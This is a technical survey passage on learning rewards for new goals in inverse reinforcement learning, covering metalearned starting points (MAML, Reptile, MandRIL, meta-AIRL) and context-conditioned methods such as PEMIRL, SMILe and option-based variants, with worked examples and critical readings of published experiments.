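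Stronger versions of these theorems wouldn't help when the goal changes. At most, they can establish that the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant, and the true reward describes the old goal, as with the moved target in the maze. The demonstrations contain no information about the new goal. In the two-group environment, they came from an expert who wanted y1, and they would have been the same whether the owner's next goal was y2 or x1.

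A guarantee for new goals therefore needs additional information. The learner could have demonstrations for several goals and an assumption about how the new goal relates to them, for instance that all of them come from the same distribution of tasks. It also needs a fresh demonstration, an instruction or something else that specifies the new goal at test time. Fu and colleagues note that a 2017 method by Amin, Jiang and Singh uses multiple training tasks to learn rewards for new ones, while they aim to generalise within the standard problem, which has a single task.

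## Metalearning a starting point for the reward network

Experience with other goals can make a new goal easier to learn. Suppose a household robot has demonstrations of people fetching a cup, a book and a lamp, and its owner now shows it twice how to fetch a vase. Two demonstrations are too few to train a neural network from random weights. But the earlier demonstrations contain evidence that furniture is an obstacle and that the goal is usually an object. Gradient-based metalearning tries to store this knowledge in the initial weights of the reward network, so that a few updates on the new demonstrations are enough.

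### MAML and Reptile

The best-known method of this kind is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Let θ be the shared initial weights and Lᵢ the loss, a measure of error, on task i. For each task, MAML first takes a trial step,

φᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

and then changes θ to reduce the loss at the adapted weights φᵢ, using fresh data from the same task:

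θ ← θ − β∇ (sum of Lᵢ(φᵢ) over the tasks).

Here α and β are step sizes. The gradient in the second formula is with respect to θ, although the loss depends on φᵢ, so MAML has to differentiate through the trial step. This requires second derivatives, which need a lot of computation if adaptation takes many steps.

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, proposed a cheaper method called Reptile. It takes k ordinary training steps on one task, starting from θ and ending at φᵢ, and then moves θ part of the way there:

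θ ← θ + ε(φᵢ − θ).

If k is 1, Reptile is on average the same as joint training, which minimises the average loss over all tasks. With more steps, the two methods converge to different weights.

One-step Reptile and MAML can move the starting point in opposite directions, as an example with a single weight θ shows. Task A has the loss ½θ², so its best weight is 0, and task B has the loss 4.5(θ − 10)², so its best weight is 10. With α = 0.1, one training step covers a tenth of the distance to the best weight on A and nine tenths on B. From θ = 5, a step therefore leads to 4.5 on A or 9.5 on B. One-step Reptile moves θ towards the average of these, which is 7. For MAML, the derivatives of the two adapted losses with respect to θ are 4.05 and −0.45, so with β = 0.1 it lowers θ to 5 − 0.1(4.05 − 0.45) = 4.64.

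| Method | Where θ settles | Loss on A after one step | Loss on B after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, or Reptile with k = 1 | 9 | 32.8 | 0.05 |
| Reptile with very large k | 5 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| MAML with one trial step | 1 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

MAML puts the starting point close to A's best weight because the learner is slow on A, whereas on B it covers most of the distance to the best weight in a single step, wherever it starts. Reptile with many steps puts the starting point midway between the two best weights, which is sensible if the learner will also take many steps on the new task.

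Nichol and colleagues found that Reptile and MAML performed about equally well in image classification with a few examples per class. They also report negative results for Reptile in reinforcement learning, where joint training was hard to beat. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that Reptile saves time and memory but has a weaker theoretical basis, because it doesn't directly optimise for fast learning.

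### Learning rewards without a discriminator

In small environments with known dynamics, researchers can replace AIRL's discriminator with dynamic programming and test whether other tasks help, without the complications of adversarial training.

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each task its own reward parameters θᵢ and maximise

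(log-probability of task i's demonstrations) − (λ/2)‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ is the average of the parameters over all tasks. The penalty pulls each reward towards the average, and λ sets how strongly. With plenty of demonstrations the first term dominates, and with one or two the reward stays close to θ̄.

They tested this on a 9-by-9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Three experts agreed about dirt, grass and lava, but one liked only silver, one liked only gold, and one liked both. They gave the algorithm 1,000 demonstrations from each of two experts and between 1 and 100 from the third. With two demonstrations from the third expert, it found a reward that led to a near-optimal policy in all five runs. Learning from the third expert alone took at least 50 demonstrations, even in the best run. Pooling all the demonstrations worked for the expert who liked both metals, but never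 produced a positive total reward for either of the others.

This is a clear success on a new goal, but the transfer was easy because the map never changed. The algorithm learned a separate number for each cell, so its reward would be useless on another map. The strength of the penalty also mattered when demonstrations were scarce, with results varying widely between runs when λ was ten times larger or smaller than the best value. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar penalty, but metalearns the centre towards which the penalty pulls the rewards.

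Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a neural network that computes rewards from images and can be applied to unfamiliar maps. Their method, MandRIL, is MAML with the maximum-entropy loss. The trial step uses this loss to update the weights on some of a task's demonstrations, and the outer step adjusts the initial weights to make the task's other demonstrations more probable after that update.

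Differentiating through this trial step is harder than in ordinary MAML because changing the initial weights changes the reward, which changes the optimal policy and therefore the states it visits. MandRIL has to differentiate through all of these dependencies, so it needs known dynamics and a finite number of states.

In Xu and colleagues' first experiment, an agent crosses a map to reach one of three objects while avoiding the other two, and prefers dirt to grass. They metatrained on 1,000 environments, adapted the reward to a few demonstrations of a new task, then rearranged the objects and measured how well the optimal policy for the adapted reward did, so a reward that had only memorised the demonstrated path would not score well. MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, even with objects that were not in metatraining. A network trained from scratch matched it only when both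 had 20 or more demonstrations.

The second experiment took place in simulated houses, where the agent had to go to an object or room, or carry an object from one place to another. Each new task came with five demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the optimal policy for the learned reward completed, averaged over three runs. (Behavioural cloning learns no reward, so its own policy is scored.)

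| Method | Carrying, familiar houses | Navigation, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Navigation, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Joint training, then fine-tuning | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| Training from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

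Metalearning improved on training from scratch by 8 to 10 percentage points on carrying tasks, but by only 1 to 3 points on navigation, where there was little room for improvement. The paper also reports overall success rates for MandRIL of 77.3% in familiar houses and 82.6% in new ones. These look too high, because the mix of tasks implied by the other rows would give about 72% and 80%.

Joint training did worse than starting from random weights in all four columns, so the other tasks helped only when the algorithm optimised the initial weights for adaptation. The study judged every reward in the table by its optimal policy, so a good starting policy can't explain the improvement. This makes the study the best evidence in this section that metalearning can improve a reward for a new goal.

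### Running AIRL from a shared starting point

For robots with continuous movements and unknown dynamics, Gleave and Habryka turned to AIRL. They did not expect their penalty to work well on a neural network, where a small change in one weight may alter the reward a lot while a large change in another does almost nothing. They combined AIRL with Reptile instead, mainly to save computing time. Their algorithm, meta-AIRL, repeats three steps:

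1. Pick a task and copy the shared weights θ into the reward network.
2. Run N steps of AIRL on that task's demonstrations, which gives the adapted weights φ.
3. Move the shared weights towards the result, with θ ← θ + ε(φ − θ).

The second step is difficult because AIRL trains a policy along with the reward, but meta-AIRL shares only the reward network between tasks. Gleave and Habryka tried two solutions. One starts each task with a new random policy, which they expected to work only where random behaviour reaches most of the environment. The other stores a separate policy for each task. If the algorithm doesn't return to a task for a long time, the policy stored for that task becomes outdated as the reward network changes, and it gives the discriminator poor training data.

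They tested both versions on a car in a valley with a flag on the hill at each end. Touching the correct flag earned 100 points and touching the other lost 100. In the fixed test, the correct flag was always on the same side within a task. Both meta-AIRL and ordinary AIRL found near-optimal solutions from a few demonstrations, so there was nothing for metalearning to improve. In the variable test, the correct flag had a fixed colour but changed sides at random between episodes. Ordinary AIRL couldn't reliably solve this even with 100 demonstrations, and meta-AIRL failed too.

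The state includes the positions of both flags, so a reward for touching the blue flag is easy to express, and the failure must come from training. Gleave and Habryka suspect that AIRL struggles when the expert has two distinct ways of behaving, here driving left or driving right. They compare this to mode collapse in GANs, where the generator produces only some of the kinds of data it should imitate. One type of environment is weak evidence for a general rule about AIRL, but the result does show that metalearning can't make up for an inner algorithm that fails, because Reptile can't find a useful starting point if AIRL makes no progress on the individual tasks.

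The experiment also favored meta-AIRL. The final test used one of the two metatraining tasks, and the published scores are the best of five runs. Even a good result would therefore have been weak evidence that the method works on unfamiliar tasks.

Gleave and Habryka also trained new policies on the learned rewards. Training failed from most random initialisations, even where the policy trained alongside the reward had performed well. The reward network had overfitted to that policy, so its rewards were a poor training signal for a policy that behaved differently.

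Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, later found the same problem with a simulated robot arm. They supplied a known reward for each task and used an AIRL-style discriminator to learn only a shared preference, such as moving the arm at a certain speed. When they learned the reward from a single task, a new agent trained with it did not pick up the preference, even on that same task, and the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was 0.18. When they learned the speed preference from several tasks at once, the correlation on an unseen task was 0.88. They trained on the tasks jointly, with no metalearned starting point, so a variety of tasks can by itself make a reward more reusable. But the preference was the same in every task and the goals were already known, so the problem was easier than inferring a new goal.

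### Driving styles as tasks

Wang, Li and Chan (2021), in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, metalearn the policy as well as the discriminator. Their method, which they also call Meta-AIRL, adapts both networks to each task and then applies a Reptile update to each, moving the shared weights towards the average of the adapted ones. (The same group has also added hand-written semantic terms to AIRL's reward, the subject of a later section.)

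The discriminator learns faster than the policy. Within each task, it gets 50 updates for every policy update, because the policy learns from the discriminator's output and needs useful feedback early. In the outer loop, the shared discriminator moves half of the way towards the average of its adapted versions, and the shared policy moves a quarter of the way towards the average of its own. Wang and colleagues tuned these values on the training tasks and report that the faster discriminator makes training more stable.

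Wang and colleagues applied the method to lane changes in simulated traffic. At each moment, the policy chooses a gap between two vehicles and decides whether to move into it, using 44 numbers that describe the positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby vehicles. Each driving style is a task. Simulated experts with different styles prefer different gaps, safety distances and accelerations, though their shared goal is to change lanes. Wang and colleagues metatrained on 3,000 demonstrations each of conservative and neutral driving, then adapted to aggressive driving with 5 to 50 demonstrations.

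They compared Meta-AIRL with a model pretrained on the two training styles and then fine-tuned, and with ordinary AIRL trained from scratch on the aggressive demonstrations. In 300 test episodes, Meta-AIRL's success rate rose faster than either baseline's and came close to 100% with about 10 demonstrations. The table shows the distance between histograms of each model's driving and the expert's, so lower is better.

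| Quantity | Meta-AIRL | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | AIRL from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Maximum speed | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Minimum acceleration | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Minimum speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The pretrained model is the more informative baseline, because it had the same access to the other two styles. Meta-AIRL's distances are 27% to 56% lower, which suggests that metatraining gave it more than general driving experience. Aggressive driving also lies beyond the two training styles, so averaging them would not have produced it. But with two training tasks, one test task and no measure of variation between training runs, we can't tell how often the advantage would appear with other styles.

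None of these results tests the reward separately from the policy. The success rates and histograms come from a policy that also began from metalearned weights, so a good starting policy could account for the whole improvement. Wang and colleagues report total reward, but they calculate it from the learned discriminator. As in ordinary AIRL, that reward is zero at every step once the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy from the expert, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean better driving.

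Their discriminator also lacks AIRL's separate shaping term, so the learned reward could produce aggressive driving in the original traffic and still fail on a different road. A direct test would be to discard the adapted policy, train a new one on the frozen reward, and compare it with a policy trained on the pretrained baseline's reward.

### Where the advantage runs out

A better starting point matters less the longer the learner trains. In the example with one weight, starting task A from 9 or from 1 gives 8.1 or 0.9 after one step, but about 0.05 or 0.005 after 50 steps. But with a neural network and few demonstrations, the starting point can have a lasting effect, because many sets of weights fit the data and the starting point influences which one training reaches. More demonstrations rule out more of these sets, which is consistent with training from scratch catching up with MandRIL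 at about 20 demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues describe this effect as a prior. In a linear model with a quadratic loss, stopping after a few steps is equivalent to assuming that the right weights follow a bell-shaped distribution around the starting point. This assumption acts much like the penalty in the gridworld. Xu and colleagues call the equivalence only a coarse approximation for a deep network. The prior depends on the training tasks. If every metatraining task involved going to an object, the starting point may not help when the new goal is to stay away from one.

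Both versions of meta-AIRL also require another round of adversarial training for each new task. The learner has to run its policy repeatedly in the new environment and keep the policy and discriminator in balance, so learning from even a few demonstrations may take a lot of practice. The discriminator can again overfit to the policy it trains with. MandRIL avoids adversarial training, but only where the dynamics are known.

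Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalize and Guide* that metatraining typically requires access to all of the training environments, while a robotics team may have recordings from many homes that it can't recreate. In their comparison on nine navigation and manipulation tasks, with few demonstrations of each, a metalearning method that uses latent task variables succeeded in 11.0% of trials on average, compared with 26.1% for AIRL trained on demonstrations from several tasks. They attribute the gap to how much of a fixed budget metatraining uses. That explanation would also apply to a metalearned starting point, which they did not test, though the budget used would matter less if many new tasks shared the same metatraining.

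The experiments by Gleave and Habryka, Xu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues change what the agent should do or prefer, but keep the dynamics the same in the demonstrations and the test. They therefore don't show whether a metalearned reward would still work if a leg were damaged or a wall moved.

All three methods also require demonstrations to be grouped by task. If aggressive and conservative driving were mixed under one label, the inner loop would fit a single reward to both. Methods with latent task variables remove this requirement by inferring the task from the demonstration. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025), for example, applies this idea to large populations of interacting agents and assumes no task labels.

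## Inferring the task from a single demonstration

Even with a metalearned starting point, the learner must still train a reward network for every new task. Alternatively, one reward network can serve all the tasks if it has an extra input that describes the current one. For example, the household robot's reward network could take an object's position as an input. One recording of a person fetching a vase shows where the vase is, and given that position, the network can score any route to it.

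Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, built this idea into AIRL. Their algorithm, PEMIRL (probabilistic embeddings for meta-inverse reinforcement learning), also learns what the extra input should contain. The demonstrations come from many tasks, but they have no labels and nobody has sorted them. PEMIRL summarises the task in a context variable m, a short list of numbers, and trains three networks that use it:

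- The inference network q(m|τ) takes a demonstration τ and gives a probability distribution over m.
- The reward function f(s,a,m) scores a step, given the task.
- The policy π(a|s,m) chooses actions, given the task.

At test time, q produces an estimate m̂ from one new demonstration. The reward f(s,a,m̂) is correct if it has the same optimal policies as the demonstrator's true reward. The numbers in m̂ don't have to be interpretable. Yu and colleagues assume that only the reward depends on the task, so the dynamics are the same for every m during training.

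### How the task can drop out

Adding m as an input doesn't guarantee that m has any effect. The same problem occurs in imitation learning with several experts. Suppose half of the demonstrations go to the kitchen and half to the bedroom. A policy that ignores its extra input and picks a room at random visits the same states as the experts overall, so GAIL's discriminator can't distinguish it from them.

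Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, gave the policy a latent code as input and a bonus when another network could recover that code from the policy's behaviour. They tested this in a two-dimensional plane, with unlabelled demonstrations from three experts who each moved in a different circle. GAIL's policy also moved in circles but didn't separate the experts, while InfoGAIL learned one circle for each code. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) adds a similar bonus to its imitation objective. Both methods are designed to produce policies, not reusable rewards.

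PEMIRL's discriminator receives m, but its classification loss doesn't train the inference network q. Without another term in the objective, q could give similar values of m for trips to the kitchen and to the bedroom, and the reward would have to average over the two goals.

### The mutual-information term

Mutual information measures how much a trajectory reveals about the task:

I(m;τ) = average of [log p(m|τ) − log p(m)]

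Here p(m) is the probability of the task before anyone sees the trajectory, and p(m|τ) is its probability afterwards. With two equally likely tasks, p(m) is 0.5. If the agent behaves the same way in both, p(m|τ) is also 0.5 and the mutual information is zero. If every trajectory reveals its task, p(m|τ) is 1 and the mutual information is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

The exact p(m|τ) is too expensive to compute, because it depends on the normalising constant for every possible m. PEMIRL uses the inference network as a substitute and maximises

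L_info = average of log q(m|τ)

over trajectories that the current reward makes likely. In the example with two tasks, the best possible L_info is −0.693 if behaviour doesn't depend on m, and 0 if q can always recover m. A confident wrong answer lowers it further: a trajectory whose true task gets a probability of 0.1 contributes −2.3. L_info plus the entropy of the tasks (0.693 in this example) can never exceed the true mutual information, so a poor inference network can't make the dependence look stronger than it is.

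The full objective also requires the reward to explain the demonstrations and q to be accurate. Yu and colleagues minimise

−I(m;τ) + α · KL(expert's trajectories ‖ model's trajectories, given m) + β · KL(p(m|τ) ‖ q(m|τ))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The "model" is the maximum-entropy distribution with f as its reward. If β is 1, the first and last terms add up to

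average of [log p(m) − log p(m|τ) + log p(m|τ) − log q(m|τ)] = average of log p(m) − L_info.

The unknown p(m|τ) cancels, and the average of log p(m) depends only on how common each task is. With α also equal to 1, the remaining objective is to maximise L_info minus the divergence from the expert's trajectories, and AIRL can already reduce that divergence.

In their experiments, Yu and colleagues multiplied L_info by 0.1. They describe this as a change to β, but the cancellation works only if β is 1, so the scaling corresponds to setting α to 10. A small weight on L_info is sensible because the term is higher when behaviour reveals the task, even if the experts' behaviour does not. Suppose cautious and impatient drivers behave identically on an empty road. A perfect reward would reproduce this, but L_info would be higher if the two types drove differently there. When every demonstration identifies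 its task, as with well-separated target positions, L_info is already at its maximum of zero, so there is no conflict.

### The two lemmas

To fit the demonstrations, PEMIRL uses the AIRL discriminator with m added throughout:

D = exp(f(s,a,m)) / (exp(f(s,a,m)) + π(a|s,m)).

L_info is harder because it is an average over trajectories from the model, and sampling them directly would require the normalising constant. The first lemma avoids the need for this constant by showing that, under deterministic dynamics, a policy trained to optimality on the reward log D − log(1 − D) generates trajectories from the model's distribution. This reward equals f − log π, as in the original AIRL, so the optimal policy gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total f.

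The lemma fails when the dynamics are random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two trajectories, whose total rewards R are 2.2 and 0. The model weights each trajectory's probability by exp(R), which is about 9 for the first and 1 for the second. It therefore gives the first trajectory a probability of about 90%, although a real policy that takes the action gets it only half the time.

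With the policy as a source of trajectories, training q is ordinary supervised learning. The algorithm runs the policy with a known m and adjusts q to give that m a higher probability. Updating f is less direct, because f doesn't appear in log q(m|τ). It affects L_info only by changing which trajectories are likely. The second lemma gives the gradient:

∇L_info = average of [log q(m|τ) · (∇F(τ) − average of ∇F for the same m)]

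where F(τ) is the sum of f over the trajectory. The subtracted average comes from differentiating the normalising constant.

For example, suppose that for one value of m the policy takes two routes equally often. If q assigns m a probability of 0.9 given the first route and 0.5 given the second, log q is −0.105 for the first and −0.693 for the second. If each route has its own adjustable reward, the gradient is about +0.147 for the first and −0.147 for the second, so the update raises the reward for the route that makes the task easier to recognise. The estimate is unbiased only if the policy is optimal for the current f. In practice the policy always lags somewhat behind f, as in ordinary AIRL.

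### From training to a new task

One round of training has six steps.

1. Draw two batches of unlabelled demonstrations, and sample a value of m from q for each demonstration in the first batch.
2. Run the policy with these values, keeping m fixed for the whole of each trajectory.
3. Update q to recover m from the policy's trajectories.
4. Update f with the second lemma to increase L_info.
5. Infer m for the second batch, and update f by training the discriminator to separate these demonstrations from the policy's trajectories.
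6. Improve the policy with TRPO.

InfoGAIL requires the probability of each latent code in advance. PEMIRL instead relies on the first step, in which common tasks automatically come up more often. Yu and colleagues also give f the usual AIRL structure, r(s,m) + γh(s′,m) − h(s,m), to make the reward usable under new dynamics. Both the state-only reward r and the shaping function h depend on the task.

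At test time, the inference network q takes one demonstration of a new task and produces m̂, an estimate of the task variable. The reward network's weights don't change. An engineer can then run the policy π(a|s,m̂) immediately (policy transfer) or train a new policy on the reward f, with m̂ as an input to f (re-optimisation).

### Copying a demonstration

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in four simulated domains. In the first, a point mass has to get around a barrier in a maze to reach a target. In the second, a robot arm sweeps an object to a target, and in the third, a Sawyer robot arm pushes a mug. Each of these three domains has 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks with different target positions. In the fourth, an ant walks forwards or backwards, so there are only two tasks.

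Two of the comparison methods also use an inference network. Meta-IL clones the demonstrated actions with a policy that depends on m̂, and Meta-InfoGAIL adds a discriminator. AIRL has no context variable and learns from all the demonstrations together. The table shows the average total reward over five runs when each method applies its policy to test tasks without further training.

| Method | Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Sawyer pusher |
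|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −51.39 | −55.65 | −259.71 | −106.88 |
| AIRL | −18.15 | 127.61 | −152.78 | −51.56 |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |

PEMIRL performs about as well as Meta-InfoGAIL overall and slightly better on the sweeper. AIRL's low scores are unsurprising, since it receives no information about which target to approach. The results in the maze and on the two robot arms show that the inference network can identify a new goal from one demonstration. But a user who only wants to copy a demonstration in the original environment gains little from learning a reward.

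### A moved barrier and a disabled ant

The reward becomes useful when the dynamics change after the demonstration. Yu and colleagues repeated the two tests from the original AIRL experiments. They showed the agent a demonstration in the original environment, then either moved the maze's barrier to the other side or shortened and disabled the ant's front legs.

| Method | What is reused | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
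|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-IL | policy | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | policy | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| PEMIRL | policy | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| AIRL | reward | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | reward | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| PEMIRL | reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | none | −5.37 | 331.17 |

PEMIRL's own policy fails in the shifted maze, as the other methods' policies do, but a new policy trained on its reward scores −9.04. PEMIRL's policy and reward come from the same training run and the same kind of demonstration, so the difference is good evidence that the reward contains something reusable that the policy doesn't. On the disabled ant, training on PEMIRL's reward achieves about 46% of the expert's score.

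The comparison with the other rewards is less informative. AIRL learned one average reward for all the tasks, and Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator doesn't take m as an input, so neither reward can represent the demonstrated target. Their failure shows that the reward must depend on the task, but not that PEMIRL is the best way to learn such a reward. A stronger baseline would have been a reward pretrained on all the tasks and then fine-tuned on the test demonstration.

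The maze test changes the dynamics and uses target positions absent from training, so it is the main evidence that a reward inferred by PEMIRL can work when both the goal and the dynamics are new. The ant test uses the same two directions as training, so the agent only has to infer from the demonstration which familiar goal to pursue under new dynamics. Yu and colleagues did not report re-optimisation for the sweeper or the Sawyer arm.

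Even in the maze, the test goals may not differ much from the training goals. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) noted that the test tasks were presumably similar to some of the training tasks. With 100 training targets in a small maze, a new target will usually be close to some of them. Targets in a part of the maze excluded from training would be a harder test.

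Learning a task from a single demonstration also takes a lot of practice. Training a new policy on PEMIRL's reward took 5.4 million simulated steps in the shifted maze, compared with 4 million on the true reward. For the disabled ant, it took 18 million steps, compared with 15 million. Training on the learned reward is thus nearly as efficient as training on the true one, but neither is practical on a physical robot without a good simulator. The original training took another 32 million steps in the maze and 13.8 million for the ant, though one such run can serve many new tasks.

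### Testing the mutual-information term

The same reviewer doubted whether PEMIRL needed the mutual-information term, because the discriminator can classify more easily by using m, and the policy then has to use m as well. The reviewer suggested dropping the term and training the inference network through the discriminator and the policy.

Yu and colleagues report that removing L_info in the shifted maze lowers the re-optimised policy's score from −14.13 (standard deviation 1.21) to −39.24 (standard deviation 3.48), so the term clearly helps. But in the published training loop, L_info is also the term that updates q. Unless something else replaced it, removing L_info would have left q close to its initial weights, which came from Meta-IL. The experiment therefore doesn't test the reviewer's alternative, and that simpler design may still work.

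The score without the term is also worse than that of AIRL, which has no context variable and scores −29.07. If the reward had simply stopped depending on m, we would expect a score close to AIRL's. Yu and colleagues don't report L_info or plot how the reward varies with m in this experiment, so the result doesn't confirm their explanation for the failure.

The complete method scores −14.13 in this experiment but −9.04 in the main one, although both use the shifted maze. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is several times the standard deviation of either result. Both scores are far above −39.24, so the difference doesn't affect the conclusion that the term helps. But small differences between PEMIRL and another method in this maze would mean little.

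The number of values in m matters less. Yu and colleagues give the true number as three, but PEMIRL scored best with one (−10.58), compared with −14.13 with three and −15.41 with five. This is surprising, since a position in a plane has two coordinates. Perhaps the targets varied mainly in one direction, which would make inference easier than it looks.

They also tested random dynamics, where the first lemma doesn't hold. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre to each movement in a maze of 60 by 100 centimetres. PEMIRL scored −17.39 and Meta-IL −30.58. This suggests PEMIRL tolerates small errors in movement, but noise of this size rarely creates the lucky outcomes that would make the lemma badly wrong.

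### Conditioning without the term: SMILe

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that PEMIRL's training tasks all had the same dynamics. A policy trained with walls in many positions might have learned to cope with a moved wall without being retrained on a reward. A paper published at the same conference tests this idea with a walking robot instead of a maze.

Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019), in *SMILe*, condition both the discriminator and the policy on a context C, which in their experiments consists of one or more demonstrations. For each context, the policy should visit the same states and take the same actions as the expert. The objective is to minimise the average over contexts of

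KL(policy's state-action pairs, given C ‖ expert's state-action pairs, given C).

SMILe trains the network that summarises C together with the discriminator, without a mutual-information term. During training, the expert's state-action pairs always come with a context from the same task, so the demonstrations must be grouped by task, which requires task labels. If the context shows a trip to the bedroom and the policy goes to the kitchen, the discriminator can detect the mismatch. This encourages the network to include the goal in its summary, much as PEMIRL's reviewer had proposed.

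SMILe's discriminator is an ordinary classifier that doesn't include the policy's action probabilities, so its reward becomes uninformative once the policy matches the expert, as in GAIL. SMILe is a method for learning adaptable policies, and its experiments don't train new policies on the learned reward.

In the first experiment, a simulated half-cheetah had to run at the speed shown in the demonstrations. The training speeds ranged from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and the test speeds lay halfway between them. With four training demonstrations per task, SMILe's average error was 0.18, compared with 0.93 for behavioural cloning with the same context. With 64 demonstrations, the errors were 0.10 and 0.47. This is a large improvement over cloning, but a policy that simply ran at the closest training speed would have an error of only 0.05. The results therefore don't show whether SMILe learned to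 run at new speeds or to choose among familiar ones. A reviewer on NeurIPS's review page for *SMILe* (2019) likewise asked for tests that extrapolate beyond the training tasks, and considered the cloning baseline weak.

The experiment on new dynamics used a two-legged walker whose physical properties varied between tasks, with 50 versions for training and 25 for testing. Given one demonstration from an unfamiliar version, SMILe reached a total reward of 3106.6, compared with 1289.9 for behavioural cloning. SMILe scored 0.71 on a scale where a policy trained only on the standard walker scores 0 and an expert trained on each test version scores 1.

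A policy can therefore adapt to new dynamics without re-optimisation if it was trained on varied dynamics. But SMILe's demonstration came from the altered walker, so it contained evidence about how that body moves, whereas PEMIRL's came from the intact ant. SMILe would suit an engineer who can record an expert using the new body, while PEMIRL's reward is still useful if no such expert exists.

Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested a task in which one demonstration usually isn't enough. An ant was given two lists of four numbers and had to choose between two locations according to a hidden rule. Each demonstration showed the correct choice for only one pair of lists. With one to eight demonstrations, SMILe chose correctly in 68% of trials and behavioural cloning in 50%, the same as guessing. The data limits performance as much as the algorithm does, because no inference network can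 recover a rule that the demonstrations don't determine.

### Dividing a task into options

PEMIRL's context stays fixed for a whole trajectory, but long tasks often have parts that require different behaviour. An option combines a policy for one such part with a rule for when to stop. A higher-level policy chooses between options.

The *oIRL* algorithm gives each option ω its own discriminator and its own state-only reward. *oIRL* (2020) uses the structure

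f_ω(s,a,s′) = r_ω(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the value of a state before the higher-level policy has chosen an option. The discriminator's loss at each step also includes the expected loss at later steps, taking into account whether the current option will continue or stop. There is no inference network, and the options describe parts of one task instead of different tasks.

According to the convergence analysis, each option's reward equals the true reward plus a constant, c_ω. If so, the rewards all describe the same goal and don't divide the task into parts. Differences between the constants can also do harm, because the higher-level policy then gains by staying with the option that has the largest constant, whatever the state.

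The experiments run the trained policy in altered environments without retraining it. The "big" ant has legs of twice the normal length, and the "amputated" ant has one shortened leg. Some tests also require the ant to get through a maze or push a block aside. The last two rows use gridworlds in which the opening or a barrier moves.

| Test | AIRL | oIRL, 2 options | oIRL, 4 options | Policy trained on the true reward |
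|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big ant | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
| Amputated ant | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
| Big ant, maze | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Amputated ant, maze | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Big ant, pushing | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Amputated ant, pushing | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Lava crossing | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Flower maze | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

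Options help most in the maze and pushing tests, where the task has distinct stages. The pattern is weaker in the plain walking tests. oIRL with two options does worse than AIRL on the amputated ant, and every learned policy scores close to zero on the big ant. The table gives no standard deviations. More importantly, the agent never uses the learned rewards in the altered environments, so these results are evidence for more robust policies but don't show that the option rewards are disentangled.

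Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine options with a context variable for the whole task. Their algorithm, MH-AIRL, has a task variable C and chooses an option Z at every step. It maximises a weighted sum of three terms:

- The first is a lower bound on the mutual information between the trajectory and C, as in PEMIRL.
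- The second is a lower bound on directed information, which measures how much the trajectory so far reveals about each new option, given the task and the earlier options.
- The third is the AIRL reward, with the current option added to the state and the next option added to the action.

The demonstrations need no task or option labels. MH-AIRL estimates C and the options for each demonstration, trains on these estimates, and repeats. Its two information terms train the policy, as in InfoGAIL, whereas PEMIRL uses its term to train the reward. MH-AIRL's learned reward therefore doesn't include the bonus for following C, so good performance by the policy doesn't show that the reward depends strongly on the task.

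Chen and colleagues tested MH-AIRL on tasks with several stages. The half-cheetah and the walker had to change speed in a set order, the ant had to pass through intermediate goals, and a robot in a simulated kitchen had to complete four household jobs in the right sequence. MH-AIRL outperformed both PEMIRL and SMILe in all four environments, with the largest improvements on the ant and in the kitchen. In the kitchen it scored 352.59 out of 400.

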